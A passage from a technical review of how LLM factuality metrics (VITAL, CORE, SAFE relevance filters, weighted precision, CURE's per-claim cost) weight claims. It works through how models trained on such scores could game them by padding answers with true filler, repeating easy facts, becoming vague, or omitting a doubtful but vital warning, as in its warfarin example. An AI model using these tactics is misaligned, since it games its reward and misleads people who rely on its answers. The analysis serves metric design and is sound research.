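| | Vital recall | 52.4 | 27.5 | 36.7 |
| | Omission flag (lower is better) | 54.3 | 68.1 | 68.5 |
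| Open-ended | FActScore | 83.6 | 83.6 | 78.8 |
| | Vital precision | 82.7 | 82.9 | 75.4 |
| | Error flag (lower is better) | 52.7 | 45.5 | 73.8 |
| | Recall of all listed facts | 24.4 | 18.6 | 23.2 |
| | Vital recall | 40.9 | 29.9 | 37.9 |
| | Omission flag (lower is better) | 87.2 | 91.2 | 88.6 |

On single-answer questions, a wrong key fact lowers FActScore by 6 points and vital precision by 24. Removing the key fact leaves both scores almost unchanged but cuts vital recall by nearly half. The error flag improves slightly when the key fact is missing, because the answer contains fewer vital claims that could be wrong. Evaluators therefore need a precision metric to catch wrong key facts and a recall metric to catch missing ones.

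The error flag separates normal answers from wrong ones most clearly, but it also marks 45% of the normal answers to single-answer questions. Some of these flags are probably correct, since GPT-4o gets some trivia wrong, and others may come from grader mistakes or gaps in the reference documents. Wanner and colleagues don't report how many normal answers had the key fact right, so the 45% is not a false-alarm rate.

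The test also favours the metrics in two ways. GPT-4o chose which information to remove or falsify by its importance to the query, then ranked the claims by much the same criterion. If its judgments of importance differed from a reader's, the test would not reveal it. GPT-4o was also told in the falsification prompt that the change would most likely be in the first sentence. Among the wrong answers to single-answer questions, average precision was only around 60% over the opening claims and rose as later, unaltered claims were included. A much simpler rule that gave extra weight to the opening claims might therefore have caught many of the same errors.

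Real mistakes are usually less isolated than these planted ones. One wrong answer describes Geronimo as a leader of the "Sioux tribe", but the same sentence places him in a band of the Chiricahua Apache. A model that made this mistake on its own would probably have got the band wrong too. The researchers also didn't train any model to raise its VITAL scores, so the results only cover errors that GPT-4o planted in ordinary answers. Answers from a model that has learned to score well may look quite different.

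### Why open-ended questions are harder

On open-ended questions, a wrong key fact lowers vital precision by only 7 points, not much more than the 5-point drop in FActScore. Most of the difference from single-answer questions arises because open-ended answers contain more vital claims, so each one has less weight. GPT-4o labelled about 4 of 22 claims vital in a normal answer to a single-answer question, but about 11 of 29 in an open-ended one. At the slightly higher counts in the wrong versions, one false vital claim lowers vital precision by about 22 points on single-answer questions and 9 on open-ended ones, close to the drops in the table.

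GPT-4o labels so many claims vital because requests like "Tell me about George Washington" have no single main point. An answer with eleven vital claims has more chances to get one wrong than an answer with four, so the error flag marks more than half of the normal open-ended answers. The omission flag is nearly useless for these answers, since the lists hold almost ten vital facts on average and 87% of normal answers miss at least one.

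A small set of vital claims also makes the score more sensitive to grader errors. If one false claim out of four or five lowers the score by more than 20 points, so does one mistake by the grader. This matters most when the score is a reward for a single answer.

### A claim's label depends on its neighbours

VITAL's labels, unlike the weights on a reference list, can change when other parts of the answer change. Wanner and colleagues print the labels for three answers about who wrote "I Wanna Dance with Somebody". In the normal answer, GPT-4o labelled the two claims crediting George Merrill and Shannon Rubicam "vital". It labelled the claim that they wrote the song specifically for Whitney Houston "okay" and the 1987 release date "less important".

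In the altered answers, some of the same statements have different labels:

| Claim | Normal | Key fact missing | Key fact wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who wrote the song | vital (two claims) | absent | vital (two claims, both false) |
| The duo wrote it specifically for Houston | okay | absent | vital |
| It came out in 1987 | less important | okay | less important |

The wrong answer has four vital claims: two false credits, a claim that the duo wrote the song, and a claim that they wrote it for Houston. If the grader accepts the last two as true, vital precision is 2/4 = 0.5. With the labels from the normal answer, it would have been zero. When the key fact was missing, no claim was vital, but the release date moved up a level because none of the remaining claims was more relevant.

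The averages suggest that the same thing happens elsewhere. Single-answer responses had 4.3 vital claims on average in the normal version and 3.6 after GPT-4o removed the key information. Some of those 3.6 may be remnants of the key fact, but others are probably less important claims that the labeller promoted to vital. The promoted claims are usually about as likely to be true as the ones they replace, which helps explain why vital precision barely changes when key information is omitted.

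A fixed test for each claim should reduce this drift. For *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026) had people label 1,913 claims from 170 answers by eleven models. The questions were about misleading information that had circulated on Japanese social media. The guidelines define importance relative to the question, not the answer. A claim is Main if it could stand on its own as a full or partial answer, Sub if it is about the subject but does not give the value the question asks for, and Irrelevant if it is unrelated. For the question "What is the capital of Japan?", "It is Tokyo" is Main, "It became the capital in 1869" is Sub, and a remark about Osaka's food is Irrelevant. "I do not know" counts as Main because it responds directly to the question.

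People seem to find the test easy to apply. Two more annotators relabelled 50 of the claims, and both agreed with the original label on 96% of them, though with so few claims the true rate could be anywhere from about 86% to 99%. Of all the claims, only 25% were Main, while 65% were Sub and 9% Irrelevant. These shares describe what models wrote, since nobody edited the answers to plant errors.

### Graders are less reliable on the claims that matter most

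Niwa and colleagues also tested how well six language models could check the claims. Given a claim and the text of the page that settles it, every model was less accurate on Main claims than on Sub claims, by 4 to 12 percentage points. The gap was statistically significant for three of the six. Among claims that the evidence could settle, about 22% were false in both groups.

Any score that gives more weight to vital claims also gives more weight to the verdicts that are most often wrong. Those wrong verdicts may help explain why vital precision on normal single-answer responses (72.8) was about ten points below FActScore (82.6). However, the questions and reference documents in VITALERRORS were different, and GPT-4o may simply have made more errors on the facts people asked for.

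An evaluator should choose a grader by its accuracy on vital claims. Claude Sonnet 5 had the highest overall accuracy of the six graders, 74.6%, but scored only 67.0% on Main claims. GPT-5.1 had nearly the same overall accuracy and scored significantly higher on Main claims, at 70.7%.

The same experiments give a reason to keep labelling and checking in separate prompts, as VITAL does. Labelling requires the question, but when the researchers added the question and the full answer to the checking prompt, all four open models became much worse at checking. LLM-jp-4, for example, accepted 54% of claims when given only the claim, the date and the relevant passage, but 93% when also given the question and answer, even though the prompt included an instruction not to treat the answer as evidence. The results for the two commercial models changed little.

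### From ranks to numerical weights

Three labels sort claims into groups, but a weighted score needs a number for each claim. One way to get these numbers is to apply linear decay to VITAL's ranking, so that the weight falls by the same amount with each rank. In the simplest version, the claim ranked i out of n gets the weight n − i + 1.

The four claims in the warfarin answer then have weights of 4, 3, 2 and 1. The false claim ranks first, so weighted precision is 6/10 = 0.60, compared with 0.75 under equal counting. With the twelve filler claims added, the weights run from 16 down to 1 and sum to 136. The false claim has a weight of 16, and precision rises to 120/136 = 0.88.

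Linear decay therefore weakens the effect of padding without removing it. The top claim's share of the total weight is

n / (n(n + 1)/2) = 2/(n + 1)

which is 40% with four claims but only 12% with sixteen. Under equal counting its share is 1/n, so linear decay never gives the top claim as much as twice its equal share. The vital label doesn't have this weakness, because filler outside the vital group has no weight at all.

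Wanner and colleagues tested a linear-decay version of precision and recall on VITALERRORS. It separated the normal, missing and wrong answers, but less strongly than the flags did. The researchers left it out of the VITAL metrics because it assumes that every claim is strictly more important than the one below it, which they consider untrue in most cases. For example, it would have to rank one of the two songwriters in the example above over the other, though they are equally important.

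They also concede that it is "not entirely clear where the weight values come from". They think good values would have to align with user preferences and might depend on the topic or the type of query. A grader could get numbers directly by applying the five-point scale that Jafari and colleagues use for listed facts to an answer's own claims, but someone would still have to decide how much more a 5 should count than a 3.

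### Filtering out irrelevant claims

A yes/no relevance filter avoids most of these choices. The grader decides whether each claim is relevant, and the score gives all relevant claims equal weight. SAFE's relevance check works this way. The SAFE paper justifies the check with the example of a model that is asked about the Eiffel Tower and mentions that the Nile is in Egypt.

The filter's effect on padding depends on how the evaluator scores rejected claims. Suppose the grader rejects the year of first sale in the warfarin answer and all the added filler. If the evaluator drops the rejected claims, as SAFE does, precision is 2/3 = 0.67 with or without the padding. The human version of FActScore kept them in the denominator, which gives 2/4 = 0.50 for the original answer and 2/16 = 0.13 for the padded one. But under both rules, the dangerous claim counts no more than the definition of warfarin.

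Song and colleagues ran SAFE's extraction steps on five texts to show that its relevance filter discards claims worth checking. The steps produced 211 claims, and the filter removed 11% of them. The researchers judged 58% of the removed claims relevant, which works out to 14 of 24. The others were tautologies or not claims at all, and a better extractor would not have produced them.

For example, a person answering a question about how the most beautiful castles were decorated wrote that Castello Maniace in Sicily was built from 1232 to 1239, and SAFE rejected the claim. Song and colleagues count this as a mistake because the castle is relevant to the question. But the date doesn't describe the castle's decoration, so the claim would probably rank as less important under VITAL's prompt. Part of the dispute is therefore about whether a claim must help answer the question or only concern its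 topic.

The same ambiguity can cause a filter to miss filler. Amatya and colleagues give examples from a trained model, such as "Garden designers design and plan gardens" and a claim that these designers consider the climate. They judged such claims irrelevant to the question, but a grader that checks only for a connection with the topic could easily accept them.

Researchers also disagree about whether irrelevant claims are common enough to justify a filter. Neither Song and colleagues nor Zhao and colleagues saw a model produce anything like the Nile example, and Zhao and colleagues point out that current models follow instructions well. But Min and colleagues' annotators marked 8% to 15% of the claims in each system's biographies as irrelevant, and Niwa and colleagues found 9%. Both figures come largely from older models, but training on a factuality score can bring irrelevant claims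 back, as in the garden designers example. A filter may therefore become useful once developers train on the score, even if it seems unnecessary for comparing ordinary models.

Vital precision filters out many more claims than SAFE does, which matters if the main worry is losing relevant ones. SAFE removed about a tenth of the claims in Song and colleagues' sample, whereas vital precision ignores about four fifths of the claims in a normal answer to a single-answer question. Giving okay claims a smaller weight, instead of none, would keep their errors in the score, but the evaluator would then have to choose that weight, which Wanner and colleagues left open.

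## Weighting claims by how informative they are

Relevance labels do not account for repetition. If an answer states one vital fact in ten wordings, a grader can reasonably label all ten claims vital. Jiang and colleagues designed CORE to remove repeated claims and claims too obvious to be informative. The work was first posted in 2024 and published in the *Findings of ACL 2025*. CORE needs no reference list and, in its basic form, does not use the question.

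Jiang and colleagues give an example of how easily a model can inflate precision with such claims. An ordinary biography of the footballer Adil Rami had a precision of 81.5%. When the prompt instead asked for something obviously true about him, repeated in several wordings, precision rose to 100%.

### How CORE selects claims

CORE runs between claim extraction and checking. The evaluator first writes generic claims that hold for almost anything in the domain. For biographies, Jiang and colleagues use nine, including "X is a person", "X exists", "X is famous" and "X has some abilities". A language model can also propose the generic claims.

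Each extracted claim c then gets a weight equal to its informativeness given the generic claims H, also called its surprisal:

w(c) = −log P(c | H)

With base-2 logarithms, a claim that is certain given H has a surprisal of 0 bits, and one with a probability of 1/64 has 6 bits.

Finally, CORE chooses which claims to keep by solving an integer programme, an optimisation problem whose variables are whole numbers. The variable xᵢ is 1 if CORE keeps claim i and 0 if it drops it:

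maximise w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

subject to xᵢ + xⱼ ≤ 1 whenever claim i entails claim j, or j entails i

One claim entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is, and CORE keeps at most one claim from any such pair. To guard against extraction errors, it requires a minimum share of the kept claims to follow from the sentences they came from. CORE also subtracts a tiny amount, ε, from every weight, so a claim with no surprisal gets a negative weight and drops out.

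Suppose a biography of an invented person, Lena Holm, yields five claims, and only her birthplace is wrong. The probabilities are made up.

| Claim | Probability given the generic claims | Surprisal | True? | Kept? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holm is a person | 1 | 0 bits | yes | no |
| Holm is an athlete | 1/16 | 4 bits | yes | no |
| Holm is a footballer | 1/64 | 6 bits | yes | no |
| Holm is a football goalkeeper | 1/512 | 9 bits | yes | yes |
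| Holm was born in Norway | 1/128 | 7 bits | no | yes |

A football goalkeeper is a footballer, and a footballer is an athlete, so CORE keeps only the one of those three claims with the highest surprisal. Precision falls from 4/5 = 0.80 to 1/2 = 0.50. If the model adds ten rewordings of "Holm plays football", ordinary precision rises to 14/15 = 0.93, but the CORE score stays at 0.50 because the goalkeeper claim entails all ten.

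CORE uses the weights only to select claims. Every claim it keeps counts equally in the precision score, whether its surprisal is 1 bit or 20. It keeps even a claim with very little surprisal if the claim isn't trivial and doesn't overlap with another.

Surprisal weights matter most when the extractor produces several versions of one fact, because they favour the most detailed version. Jiang and colleagues give the example of Michael Collins, whom one claim describes as the Command Module Pilot of Apollo 11 in 1969 and another only as a pilot. With equal weights, the programme could keep either version, and if it kept "was a pilot", nobody would check the mission or the year.

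Evaluators who install the software have to switch these weights on, because Jiang and colleagues made equal weights the default. To exclude trivial claims, the method sets a claim's weight to zero when a standard entailment classifier finds that a generic claim entails it. A misprint in the paper's formula reverses this rule, setting the weight to zero for every claim that the generic claims do not entail.

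### Splitting a fact into parts

Equal counting gives a fact more weight if the extractor splits it into more claims. Surprisal avoids this when the parts are independent. If knowing that a person was born in Norway gives no information about whether she is left-handed, the probability of both is the product of the two probabilities. Logarithms turn products into sums, so

w(A and B) = w(A) + w(B)

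A single claim that states both the birthplace (7 bits) and left-handedness (3 bits) has 10 bits, the same as the two separate claims together. CORE deducts a small ε from each claim, so it favours the combined claim, which loses ε once instead of twice.

However, the CORE score gets only part of this benefit. If the extractor produces only the two separate claims, neither entails the other, so CORE keeps both and precision counts them as two claims. Splitting is harmless only in a score that sums the claims' surprisals.

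When the parts are not independent, the weight of the combined claim no longer equals the sum of their weights. Jiang and colleagues give the example of a coin toss, where the two parts exclude each other. A model that doesn't know the result could claim both that the coin landed heads and that it landed tails, and one of the two claims would be true. With equal weights, CORE would keep those two claims and give a precision of 50%. The combined claim is impossible, so its surprisal is higher than the sum of the parts. With surprisal as the weight, CORE therefore keeps the combined claim instead, and precision is zero.

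Splitting a claim into parts that tend to occur together increases its total weight. Suppose 1 person in 128 has a medical degree (7 bits), 1 in 64 has worked in a hospital (6 bits), and half of those with the degree have worked in a hospital. A single claim that Holm has the degree and has worked in a hospital then has a probability of 1/256, or 8 bits, but the two separate claims total 13 bits. An exact calculation would give the second claim only the 1 bit it adds to the first. CORE compares each claim only with the generic claims, so it counts the shared information twice.

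Such partial overlap is common in ordinary text. *TriQua* (2026), a factuality metric that extracts facts together with their context, gives the example of a sentence about Ronaldo winning two trophies at the Brazilian club Corinthians. The sentence yields one fact for each trophy, and both facts include that he played for Corinthians. Neither fact entails the other, so an entailment check would not remove the overlap.

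CORE also relies on approximations that can break the balance even for independent facts. Jiang and colleagues found it more stable to compare a claim with one generic claim at a time and take the lowest surprisal:

w(c) ≈ the smallest value of −log p(c | h) over the generic claims h

The lowest value for each part can come from a different generic claim, but the combined claim has to use the same generic claim for both parts. Suppose "Holm has won an award" has a probability of 0.2 given that she is famous and 0.1 given that she has some abilities, while "Holm can swim" has a probability of 0.5 given that she is famous and 0.8 given that she has some abilities. The separate claims use the highest probabilities, 0.2 and 0.8, which give 2.3 + 0.3 = 2.6 bits. The highest probability for the combined claim is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1, which gives 3.3 bits. In this case, splitting the claim lowers its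 total weight.

The entailment check also compares claims in pairs, so it misses a claim that follows only from two others together. If an answer states that Anna is older than Ben, that Ben is older than Carl, and that Anna is older than Carl, CORE keeps all three claims even though the third adds no information.

The probabilities are rough model estimates. Jiang and colleagues used RoBERTa-large, a small language model they trained on human judgments of how likely one statement is given another. In *Always Tell Me The Odds*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) describe earlier models of this type as small and naively tuned to match human ratings. They got better estimates on several tasks by training larger models on more data. They also note that a language model asked directly for a probability tends to choose from a few common values, such as 10% or 75%. This rounding matters because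 a claim with a probability of 1% has 6.6 bits of surprisal, while one with a probability of 0.1% has 10.

### Tests with trivial and repetitive text

To test CORE, Jiang and colleagues trained models to write bad biographies that score well. For five people, they wrote one text full of trivial facts and one that repeated easy facts or listed several alternatives for uncertain ones. Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 used these as examples to write many more. The researchers then fine-tuned Mistral and GPT-2 to produce each style in response to an ordinary request for a biography. Both models are small and old; GPT-2 dates from 2019 and this version of Mistral from 2023.

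The table shows the precision (in per cent) of Mistral's texts without and with CORE. The normal texts come from the model before this fine-tuning.

| Domain and base metric | Normal | Trivial | Repetitive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies, FActScore | 54.0 → 49.6 | 83.0 → 36.2 | 78.0 → 21.9 |
| Biographies, SAFE | 61.7 → 61.3 | 84.8 → 29.6 | 80.6 → 14.5 |
| Culture and entertainment, FActScore | 81.5 → 79.7 | 88.7 → 40.4 | 87.9 → 26.4 |
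| Geography, FActScore | 79.9 → 78.3 | 86.7 → 53.7 | 84.9 → 32.7 |
| Geography, VeriScore | 78.7 → 76.9 | 67.4 → 5.1 | 78.9 → 12.7 |
| Medicine, SAFE | 83.4 → 71.3 | 83.6 → 4.2 | 87.3 → 1.8 |

Without CORE, trivial and repetitive biographies scored far higher than normal ones. Even GPT-2, which can state few true facts about most of the people in the test, reached 82.2% on FActScore with trivial biographies. Its repetitive biographies scored only 35.4%, probably because repetition helps only if the model can state at least one true fact to repeat. With CORE, GPT-2's scores fell to 0.7% for trivial biographies and 5.4% for repetitive ones.

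The gains were much smaller in the other domains, where normal texts already scored about 80%. Without CORE, trivial medical answers scored almost the same as normal ones. VeriScore scored trivial texts lower than normal ones even without CORE, perhaps because it extracts only verifiable claims.

Removing repetition alone cannot explain the lowest scores. If a text repeats one true fact twenty times, CORE should keep one true claim and give a precision of 100%. A score of 21.9% therefore suggests that, in many texts, CORE kept either no claims or a false one. The second is quite likely, because surprisal weights favour the most specific wording of a fact, which is also the wording most likely to contain an error.

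CORE also lowered the score of normal medical answers by 12 points, much more than in any other domain. This could mean that normal medical answers contain many obvious or repeated claims, or that the filter removes true claims that a patient would want to know. The averages do not show which explanation is right.

In another test, Jiang and colleagues had GPT-3.5 falsify some of the true claims in Mistral's biographies and then added trivial or repetitive sentences to see whether this padding could hide the errors.

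| Version of the biography | FActScore | With CORE |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 54.0 | 49.6 |
| Falsified | 47.7 | 41.0 |
| Falsified, plus 2 trivial sentences | 50.4 | 41.5 |
| Falsified, plus 6 trivial sentences | 54.2 | 42.1 |
| Falsified, plus 10 trivial sentences | 57.0 | 42.2 |
| Falsified, plus 10 repetitive sentences | 56.2 | 43.0 |

Adding six trivial sentences to the falsified biographies was enough to raise their FActScore above that of the originals, but it barely changed their CORE score. Falsification had lowered FActScore by only 6.3 points, so a little padding could offset the drop. For texts about culture and entertainment, where falsification lowered FActScore by 9.1 points, it took 50 trivial sentences to exceed the original score.

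The evidence from ordinary text is weaker. Jiang and colleagues took 40 normal Mistral texts. CORE had removed a low share of the claims from half of them and a high share from the other half. One annotator rated how repetitive and how trivial each text was. Repetitiveness averaged 2.80 in the low group and 2.85 in the high group, and triviality averaged 1.50 and 1.70. The researchers conclude that the share of removed claims correlates well with both qualities, but these numbers provide almost no support for that. With 20 texts in each group, the 0.05 difference in repetitiveness equals one rating point on a single text.

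CORE can matter even for ordinary text that wasn't deliberately padded. In one example, the extractor split a Mistral answer about North Sentinel Island into 80 claims, including "North Sentinel Island is a location", two separate statements that the Sentinelese are a people, and fragments such as "Despite the risks." Much of the repetition came from the extractor. Applying CORE changed the answer's precision by more than 80%.

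None of these tests used the CORE score as a reward. They show that CORE blocks two tricks its designers already knew about, but a model trained to raise the score could find others. Jiang and colleagues caution that CORE may not stop every kind of text written to score well.

### An incentive to be vague

One such trick is to make claims less specific. In the Lena Holm example, suppose she is a defender, so the claim that she is a goalkeeper is false. CORE would still keep that claim and drop the true claim that she is a footballer, because the false claim entails it. The birthplace is also wrong, so the answer would score 0/2. An answer that called her a footballer without naming a position would score 1/2. A model that is unsure of her position therefore does better to leave it out.

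Leaving out an uncertain detail can be honest, but the incentive to leave details out also applies to useful ones. Jiang, Liu and Van Durme (2025), in *Conformal Linguistic Calibration*, trained a model to replace uncertain claims with vaguer ones and used FActScore with CORE to measure the effect on biographies. All four rewriting models they tested raised the score, including an off-the-shelf Llama 3 8B. In one example, a rewriter changed a man's exact date of birth to the year 1994 at one confidence level. At a higher level, it wrote that he was born on "a day that is not a typical or common birthdate".

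CORE does not prevent this because it penalizes vagueness only when a claim becomes trivial. A year of birth has less surprisal than an exact date, but both count as one claim in the final score.

### Surprising facts that do not matter

The main objection to surprisal weights is that they measure how hard a claim is to guess, not how much it matters. Summarization researchers had already separated the two. *An information theoretic model for summarization, and some basic results* (2019) argues that a theory of summaries must account for the importance of information as well as its likelihood. *A Simple Theoretical Model of Importance for Summarization* (2018) defines redundancy, relevance and informativeness separately and derives importance from all three. CORE's basic weights and entailment check cover redundancy and informativeness, but not relevance.

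Jiang and colleagues offer an optional multiplier to fill this gap:

w′(c) = REL(s) · w(c)

Here s is the sentence that the claim came from, and REL(s) is 1 if a language model judges the sentence relevant and 0 if not. A claim from an irrelevant sentence gets a weight of zero, and the deduction of ε then removes it. The multiplier is a yes/no filter, much like SAFE's relevance check. It applies to whole sentences, so if one sentence says that ibuprofen is safe with warfarin and gives the year it went on sale, both claims pass.

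The table compares four scores for the warfarin answer. As before, the false claim that the two drugs are safe together has 1 bit and the year of first sale has 6.6 bits. Suppose that the claim about paracetamol has 3 bits, the definition of warfarin has 4, and each new filler fact has 6.6, and that each claim has its own sentence. The last column shows precision weighted by surprisal after trivial and entailed claims are removed. CORE does not calculate this score.

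| Version of the answer | Equal counting | CORE | CORE with relevance | Weighted by surprisal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As written | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Twelve rewordings of the definition of warfarin added | 0.94 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Twelve different filler facts added | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.67 | 0.99 |

CORE removes the rewordings but keeps all twelve distinct filler facts, because facts such as a tablet's colour or an inventor's career are neither trivial nor repetitive. The relevance filter removes the filler and gives the same 0.67 as SAFE's check. Weighting by surprisal gives a worse score than counting claims equally, because the vital claim accounts for only 1 of the answer's 14.6 bits.

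The question can also help an evaluator decide which of two overlapping claims to keep. *DailyReport* (2026), a benchmark for systems that search the web and write reports, has a language model remove duplicate claims and claims that another claim fully covers. Its prompt tells the model to keep the shorter version if it contains the fact the question needs, and the fuller one otherwise. CORE keeps whichever version has higher surprisal, even if the extra detail is useless to the reader. Training for the medical model Baichuan-M3 also included deduplication.

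For yes-or-no questions, the weight of a claim can depend heavily on whether it is true. The model that estimates probabilities might give the false claim that the drugs are safe together a probability of 5%, which is a surprisal of 4.3 bits. The correct warning would then have a probability of 95% and a surprisal of only 0.07 bits. If the evaluator's generic claims included "painkillers like ibuprofen are dangerous with warfarin", CORE would drop the warning as trivial, even though it answers the patient's question.

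## Combining weighted claims into one score, and what each formula pays for an extra claim

An evaluator who has a weight and a verdict for every claim still needs a formula to combine them into one score. Suppose an answer has total weight W, and the model could add a claim of weight w that is true with probability q. Training on the score encourages the addition if it raises the expected score, which depends on the formula. The derivations below are original unless credited to a source. They assume that the grader makes no mistakes and that an added claim leaves the other weights unchanged, which rules out schemes such as linear decay.

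### Weighted precision

Let P be the weighted precision of the answer so far. Its true claims have a total weight of PW, so the expected precision after the addition is (PW + wq)/(W + w). Subtracting P gives

change in P = w(q − P) / (W + w)

As under equal counting, the sign of the change depends only on whether q is above or below P. A smaller weight makes the change smaller, but only a weight of zero removes it. Filler that is certain to be true (q = 1) and has any positive weight therefore raises the score of any answer that contains an error.

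Suppose the claims in the warfarin answer have weights of 5 (safe together), 2 (alternative painkiller), 0.5 (what warfarin is) and 0.5 (year of first sale). The first is false, so P = 3/8 = 0.375. Adding twelve true filler claims with a weight of 0.5 each raises P to 9/14 ≈ 0.64.

The first of these filler claims adds 0.04, compared with 0.05 under equal counting. Four add 0.125 under both methods, and all twelve add 0.27, compared with 0.19 under equal counting. The twelve add more under weighting because weighting has also lowered P, and a true claim adds more when P is low.

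The weights still keep the padded answer well below the corrected one, which scores 1. The model would need 24 filler claims to reach 0.75, the score the unpadded answer gets when all claims count equally. But in reinforcement learning, if the model doesn't know about the interaction, every answer in a group may contain the error, and the padded ones will then score highest.

Dou, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained the medical model Baichuan-M3 with a weighted score of this kind. In *Baichuan-M3*, they warn that padding can shrink a penalty based on the share of false claims. They therefore divide the weight of the refuted and uncertain claims by the total weight, and say this weighted denominator "neutralizes" the inflation of claim counts. But apart from a tiny constant, their reward is P − 1, so adding true filler still raises it. They also remove duplicate claims, which should stop padding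 by repetition but not padding with distinct facts.

Their weights probably do little to separate filler from vital claims. A claim's weight is its highest cosine similarity (a measure of how close two texts are in meaning) to any sentence in the answer. Those sentences include the one the claim came from, so a filler claim that has a short sentence to itself should get close to the maximum weight.

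Adding 1 to the denominator of precision rewards filler even when every claim in the answer is true. Chen and colleagues use S/(T + 1) as their precision term, which has the same effect as adding one false claim to every answer. An answer with four true claims and no false ones scores 0.80, and a fifth true claim raises the score to 0.83. This may help explain why, in one of their ablations, a model trained on this term alone wrote more supported claims than before. Its answers won only 43.5% of comparisons with the original model's, which Chen and colleagues take as a sign that some of the facts were less relevant.

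### Leaving out a doubtful vital claim

The same formula rewards a model for leaving out the claim the reader needs. Suppose the model has written the other three claims, which are all true, so P = 1 and W = 3. The model gives its claim about taking the two drugs together a 90% chance of being true. Adding that claim changes the expected score by 5 × (0.9 − 1)/8 = −0.063. Under equal counting, the change would be −0.1/4 = −0.025, so the weight of 5 makes the expected loss two and a half times as large.

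A larger weight never reverses this. As w grows, the expected loss approaches P − q, which is 0.1 here. A model trained on weighted precision would therefore learn to explain what warfarin is and say nothing about ibuprofen, even when it is probably right about ibuprofen. Wanner and colleagues' metric would not detect the omission either, since vital precision barely changed when they removed the key fact.

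The confidence a model needs before it answers the question also rises with the precision of its other claims. A vital claim with a 70% chance of being true raises the expected score if the other claims have a precision of 0.6, but lowers it if they have a precision of 0.95.

Dou and colleagues call a related problem "Penalty-Induced Conservatism", in which a model shortens its answers to avoid penalties. Their weighting doesn't address it, because an answer with no false claims has an error share of zero, no matter what it leaves out. They rely instead on a separate reward for how well the answer does its task.

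### Weighted sums and a cost per claim

A weighted sum adds up the weights of the true claims and has no denominator. An extra claim adds wq on average, which is positive for any claim that could be true. The model therefore never gains on average by omitting a doubtful vital claim, but it can also keep increasing its reward by adding filler and guesses. In the warfarin example, the padded answer scores 9 and the corrected one scores 8.

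The evaluator can subtract a fixed penalty c for every claim, true or false. An extra claim then adds wq − c to the score, so filler lowers the score when wq is below c. With c = 0.6, each true filler claim of weight 0.5 lowers the score by 0.1.

Liu and Wang (2026), in *Think Through Uncertainty*, use a per-claim cost in CURE, a training method that counts all claims equally. The model reasons about the question and then lists its claims, each with a confidence between 0 and 1. Earlier stages of training teach it the format and bring its confidence closer to its actual accuracy. The last stage is reinforcement learning with the reward

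(z₁ − ε) + (z₂ − ε) + … + (z_N − ε)

Here z is 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one, and ε is the penalty subtracted for each claim, which Liu and Wang set to 0.6. They include it because a model could otherwise raise its reward by making a lot of claims, many of them wrong. A true claim adds 0.4 to the reward and a false one subtracts 0.6, so an extra claim raises the expected reward only if its chance of being true is above 60%.

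Liu and Wang tried six values of ε from 0 to 1. The value 0.6 gave the best trade-off between accuracy and recall, while 1.0 made the model conservative and reduced recall. This is expected from the formula, because at ε = 1 a true claim adds nothing to the reward and a false one subtracts a full point.

With ε = 0.6, the share of correct claims reached 84.4% on FactBench, a set of questions that tend to provoke errors, compared with 77.1% for Chen and colleagues' method. The reward accounts for only part of this difference, because accuracy was already 82.5% before the last stage and CURE also drops claims with confidence below 0.8 from the final answer.

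The per-claim penalty does not prevent true filler, which still earns 0.4 per claim when all claims count equally. Amatya and colleagues found a similar weakness in a reward they call FactGRPO, where a true claim that doesn't address the prompt earns as much as one that does. To prevent filler, Liu and Wang use a gate that replaces the whole answer's score with −1 unless the answer has the right format and scores above 0.7 for relevance, verifiability and faithfulness to the model's own reasoning.

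The table applies three of these sums to the warfarin answer. The CURE column shows the reward for answers that pass the gate.

| Version of the answer | Weighted sum | Weighted sum, cost of 0.6 per claim | CURE (equal weights, cost of 0.6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| As written | 3.0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Dangerous claim deleted | 3.0 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Dangerous claim corrected | 8.0 | 5.6 | 1.6 |
| Twelve true filler claims added | 9.0 | −0.6 | 5.4 |

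A fixed penalty of −1 is a weak deterrent when the sum can grow without limit. Even if the corrected answer is sure to pass CURE's gate, the padded one has a higher expected reward whenever its chance of passing exceeds 41%. The penalty can also encourage malformed answers. An answer with two false claims and no true ones scores −1.2, so a model that is likely to get its claims wrong would do better with a malformed answer, which scores −1.

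Combining weights with a fixed deduction per claim puts the four versions in a much better order, but it lowers the confidence required for vital claims. A claim raises the expected score if its probability of being true, q, is above c/w, which is 0.12 for the vital claim. Suppose the model assigns an 85% probability to the drugs being unsafe together and 15% to their being safe. After stating that they are unsafe, it can gain another 5 × 0.15 − 0.6 = 0.15 on average by also stating that they are safe, which would give the patient contradictory advice.

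Increasing the penalty for false claims is the usual way to discourage guessing. On questions with a single answer, *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer. Answering then raises the expected score only if the model's confidence is above t. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) also shows that a fixed penalty for wrong answers sets a fixed confidence threshold. CURE applies the same rule to each claim. Dividing its scores of 0.4 for a correct claim and −0.6 for a false one by 0.4 gives 1 and −1.5, and −1.5 is the penalty for t = 0.6.

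To apply the same threshold to claims of any weight, the evaluator can score each claim w(z − t), but true filler then pays again. Scoring each claim w(z − t) − c combines the two charges, and a claim pays only if

q > t + c/w

With t = 0.6 and c = 0.25, the vital claim raises the expected score if its probability of being correct is above 0.65, and the alternative painkiller claim does so above 0.725. Filler with a weight of 0.5 would need a probability above 1.1, so adding it always lowers the expected score. The corrected answer scores 2.2, the answer with the dangerous claim deleted 0.45, the answer as written −2.8 and the padded answer −3.4. An empty answer scores 0, so the model scores higher by giving no answer than by giving the dangerous advice.

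This formula has drawbacks too. The definition of warfarin also has a weight of 0.5, so the model raises its score by dropping it, even if the reader is new to the drug. And if the extractor splits the vital claim into two halves of weight 2.5, the formula subtracts c twice for the same information.

### Weighted recall and the harmonic mean

A claim that matches nothing on the reference list doesn't change weighted recall. A claim that would match a listed fact of weight w if true adds, on average, wq divided by the list's total weight. A wrong guess doesn't lower the score, so a model rewarded only for recall does best by stating anything that might match. In the warfarin example, it could say both that the drugs are safe together and that they aren't.

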